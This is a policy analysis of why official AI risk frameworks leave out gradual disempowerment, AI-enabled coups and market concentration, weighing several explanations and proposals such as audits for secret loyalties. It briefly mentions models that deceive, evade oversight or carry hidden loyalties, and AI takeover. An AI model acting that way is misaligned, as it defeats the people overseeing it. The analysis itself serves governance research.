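Many lists suit sudden disasters better than slow ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture the decisive hypothesis, in which an extremely capable AI system causes one overwhelming event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment at which humanity failed. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social risks, build up until they pass critical thresholds and together cause a catastrophe.

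In the accumulative hypothesis, the threshold is the amount of damage a society can absorb. Suppose a country's institutions can absorb 100 units of damage, and five trends, such as job losses and growing distrust of the news, each cause 25. Five assessors, each judging one trend, could all call theirs tolerable even though the total is 125. The trend that takes the country over the limit is no worse than the others, so testing the latest model for something new would not reveal the danger. A large part of the difficulty is that no such scale exists for real institutions.

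This explains OpenAI's list rather well, because OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure by testing a model's capabilities. It also explains why a company can list disinformation, fraud and cyberattack separately and never consider their combined effect. It explains other documents less well. The EU Code allows other criteria for risks beyond its four compulsory ones, and Microsoft sets no thresholds for two of its entries. Scientific assessments need no threshold, yet the International AI Safety Report of 2026 has only a few sentences on gradual disempowerment.

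### Rules about one model or one company

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* observes that many new risk management practices focus on the model. Companies test it, filter its inputs and outputs, and restrict access to its weights. Supporters argue that acting during training and release can prevent many later misuses at once. This approach is sensible for biological weapons, where one model could be decisive, but much less useful for a harm to which every model contributes a little.

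Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, trace the problem to policymakers treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They argue that policymakers therefore fail to see that some advanced systems have become centres of power themselves. Product law, for example, covers defective products, and software that judges loans better than the loan officer it replaces is not defective, however much influence people lose as a result.

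That criticism is less convincing for platforms, because the DSA, a platform law, goes further on slow, diffuse harms than any of the AI-specific rules. The idea of AI as a centre of power also fits gradual disempowerment better than coups, in which the AI is a tool and whoever gives it orders holds the power.

The focus on single models explains much of what the EU Code and the three state laws leave out. It does not explain why they omit coups, because a secret loyalty can exist in a single model and exclusive access can arise within a single company. It also does not explain why the UN panel's report does not mention gradual disempowerment, since that report has a section on the AI supply chain.

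### Other authorities already responsible

Some organisations that write these lists say they leave out or demote risks that are handled elsewhere. The EU Code's drafters moved most harms to fundamental rights to an optional appendix, partly because other laws already dealt with them. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes, and the International AI Safety Report leaves some wider effects to other assessments. The UN panel is not allowed to discuss military uses.

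Existing law is a good reason to leave market concentration off these lists, but a weaker one for AI-enabled coups, because neither criminal law nor military rules require an AI company to check a commercial model for hidden loyalties.

No authority is responsible for gradual disempowerment. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions, the British government treats lost income tax as a budget problem, and the UN panel leaves decisions to states. Each position is defensible by itself, but together they allow everyone to leave a diffuse risk to somebody else.

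### Thin or recent evidence

Timing explains some of the gaps. Lists from before 2025 predate both research reports, and OpenAI published its current framework in the same month as the report on coups. But by the summer of 2026, Anthropic and xAI had both revised their frameworks without adding either risk as a category.

The evidence for gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups is also mostly theoretical, but so is the evidence for a takeover by misaligned AI, which the International AI Safety Report discusses at length. Researchers studying misalignment have laboratory results on deception and evading oversight, and a few experiments on hidden loyalties provide similar evidence for coups. Market concentration has better evidence than most listed risks, but the report's 2026 edition dropped its section on it.

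New risks also face a circular test. The EU Code selected its compulsory risks partly according to whether major international frameworks already recognised them. If every list required this, a new risk would have to be on one list before it could join another. The test protects companies from passing fashions in research, but it favours dangers that people were already worried about several years earlier.

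### Authors who could be the culprits

The most cynical explanation is that companies and governments leave out risks that they themselves would cause. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an April 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no company will write binding rules about its own market concentration. The post scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and systemic risks had the lowest average, at 0.30, and alignment and control had the highest, at 1.04. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's framework scored 2.3 and 0.0.

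Those scores only partly support the argument. The post puts regulatory capture and the concentration of AI laboratories in a separate category, "governance and institutional" risks, which had the second-highest average score, 0.85. Anthropic scored 1.3 there and Google DeepMind 1.0, well above their economic scores, though other risks in the category may have raised the figures. The scores are also one person's judgements, although the author has published the reasoning for them.

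The post also offers a more charitable explanation, that authors cover the risks they already have tools for. AI companies test models every day, so they write rules about testing. Addressing job losses from AI would need coordinated work by labour ministries, schools and welfare systems. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly suggests that coverage may depend on a topic's maturity and on whether technical or legal frameworks for it exist. A company with no bad intentions would produce much the same list as one that wanted to protect itself, so readers cannot infer the motive from the list alone.

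Several cases count against self-interest as a general explanation. Independent experts wrote the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report, and the Safety Report's writers included co-authors of both 2025 research reports. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter, recommends controls on chief executives and tells its models to refuse illegitimate requests for power, even from Anthropic. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter not to concentrate power unduly.

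Other cases fit this explanation better. The British government lists the dominance of technology companies as a chronic risk but has no comparable entry for a government using AI against its own citizens. The three state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. These exclusions have ordinary legal reasons, since a state has little authority over federal agencies and EU members keep control of their own defence, but they also protect the officials best placed to attempt a coup.

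### The explanations against the cases

| Explanation | Where it fits best | What it fails to explain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No culprit | Gradual disempowerment in the three state laws | Coups on any list; the duty to assess civic discourse in the DSA | Inference from how the laws define harm |
| No capability threshold | Gradual disempowerment and market concentration at OpenAI | Coups, which involve some testable capabilities; gaps in scientific assessments, which need no threshold | Documented in OpenAI's criteria |
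| One model or company at a time | Gradual disempowerment and market concentration in the EU Code | Secret loyalties and exclusive access; gaps in the UN panel's report | Partly documented in the second draft of the EU Code |
| Other authorities responsible | Market concentration; military coups in the UN panel's report | Gradual disempowerment, which no authority covers | Documented for the EU Code, Meta and both scientific assessments, though mostly for other harms |
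| Thin or recent evidence | Gradual disempowerment and coups in lists from before mid-2025 | Market concentration; the long treatment of AI takeover | Partly documented in the second draft of the EU Code |
| Authors who could be culprits | Market concentration and misuse by executives in developer frameworks | Gaps in texts by independent experts; Anthropic's rules on power | Inference about motives |

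Several obstacles make it hard for gradual disempowerment to enter official risk lists. It lacks a culprit, a threshold, a single responsible model and a responsible authority, and the evidence for it is mostly theoretical. Removing any one obstacle would probably not be enough. Even if researchers found a good measure, the EU Code's procedure would still apply to one model at a time.

When market concentration is missing from an official AI risk list, the reason is usually that competition authorities already deal with it. Their work covers prices and mergers but not the political influence of a dominant firm.

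The absence of AI-enabled coups from official risk lists is poorly explained. The only documented reason that applies to them is the UN panel's exclusion of military matters. The most likely explanation is that the research is recent and that outsiders and misbehaving models are habitually treated as the threat. Self-interest may contribute, but no document establishes it. A better test would be whether companies resist a regulator's proposal to add coups, but no regulator has yet proposed making them a compulsory entry.

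### The case for leaving them off

The work involved is a strong argument for short lists. Every risk that a company identifies under the EU Code needs a full assessment, so thirteen compulsory risks instead of four would more than triple the work. The repository has 1,725 entries but no estimates of their likelihood or severity, so a company cannot use it to decide where to begin. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* found provisions with enforcement in only 2% of its results when it grouped the risks into eight categories. Its author concludes that further declarations add little and that there are too few inspections and sanctions.

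A developer is also badly placed to assess a society. It may know that a ministry has bought its model, but not whether officials still check the answers or whether voters could reverse the decision to automate. Finding out would require monitoring customers closely, which many of them would rightly resist. The developer would then have to decide how much influence citizens ought to have, which is a question for voters and parliaments. Asking a few AI companies to answer it would give them more political power.

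Listing a risk can also lead to empty reports, as it has under the DSA. An annual assessment of gradual disempowerment might consist of a few pages about AI literacy and a promise to keep monitoring the risk. Such a report may be worse than none if it lets a minister claim that someone is dealing with the problem.

These are good reasons not to make AI companies assess gradual disempowerment under a capability threshold. They are much weaker reasons to leave it out of scientific assessments, which can describe a risk without creating any duty, or to reject a requirement to consider it. The argument for short lists also doesn't settle which risks to include. The 272 experts put power centralisation in their top five, so a five-entry list could well include it.

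The objection about having to assess a society hardly applies to AI-enabled coups. A developer can, without forecasting politics, record who has unrestricted access to its strongest model, search the training data for attempts to plant a hidden loyalty in the model, and report the results to its board. The report could still be uninformative, especially if the suspect signs it, but an outside auditor with access to the records could reduce that risk.

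Even the DSA's weak reports were of some use, because reviewers could see which evidence was missing. A new entry in the EU Code might produce equally weak reports that no outsider could criticise, since companies may keep most of their assessments confidential.

### Proposals for listing them, and who would have to act

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct alternative to the EU's short list. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 papers from 1,781 documents and sorted what they found into 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. When Slattery and colleagues coded the taxonomy, they found 18 of their own 24 subdomains in it, including power centralisation and loss of human agency. Uuk and Slattery co-authored both projects, so the two are not independent. Kasirzadeh also worked on the taxonomy.

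Uuk and colleagues say they follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but they describe such risks as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. This is looser than the Act's wording, so their taxonomy can include dangers that fall outside the law. The taxonomy also records what academics have written about, which may differ from what is likely to happen. Uuk and colleagues present it as a guide for setting priorities and developing regulation, and it creates no duty unless a regulator adopts it.

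Different proposals would put the work on different people. The levels below are an unofficial reading of what each would require.

| Proposal | Duty | Who would have to act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the 13 categories of Uuk and colleagues compulsory in the EU Code | Assess each category, set measurable tiers and specify safeguards | Companies that sign the Code | 4 |
| Use the 24 subdomains of Slattery and colleagues as a checklist | Consider each one in design reviews and record how the company handled the relevant ones | Developers and auditors, voluntarily | 2 |
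| Audit models for secret loyalties, as Forethought recommends | Search for hidden goals and report the result | Developers, if a regulator required it | 3 |
| Monitor concentration in AI infrastructure, as *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* recommends | Measure it regularly | Governments | 3 |
| Report large workforce changes caused by AI, from the same post | Notify an authority once the change passes a set size | Employers | 4, though the required measure is only a report |

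Making all 13 categories compulsory is the most ambitious proposal and the most vulnerable to the argument for short lists. Regulators would need measurable tiers for each category, and nobody has produced convincing tiers for power. More modestly, regulators could use the taxonomy to expand the examples that companies must draw on when they compile their own lists. That would keep gradual disempowerment at level 2 and place little burden on each company, but companies could still set that risk aside.

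The checklist has a similar weakness. A developer that ticks "loss of human agency" may have considered only users who rely too much on a chatbot, because the subdomain covers that too. An entry that named the replacement of officials, soldiers or whole workforces would be harder to tick without considering those risks.

Employer reporting fits gradual disempowerment better than any test of a model, because employers decide whom to replace. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* compares such reporting with the rule that banks must report large exposures to a single borrower. Suppose companies had to report replacing more than a tenth of their staff with AI within a year. A bank with 20,000 employees that replaced 2,500 of them would have to report it, and an authority could add up such reports across the economy, which no single developer can do. But a new bank that opened with 300 employees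 and used AI for the rest of the work would report nothing, because it had replaced nobody. So the authority would also need figures on how many people new firms hire for a given amount of business.
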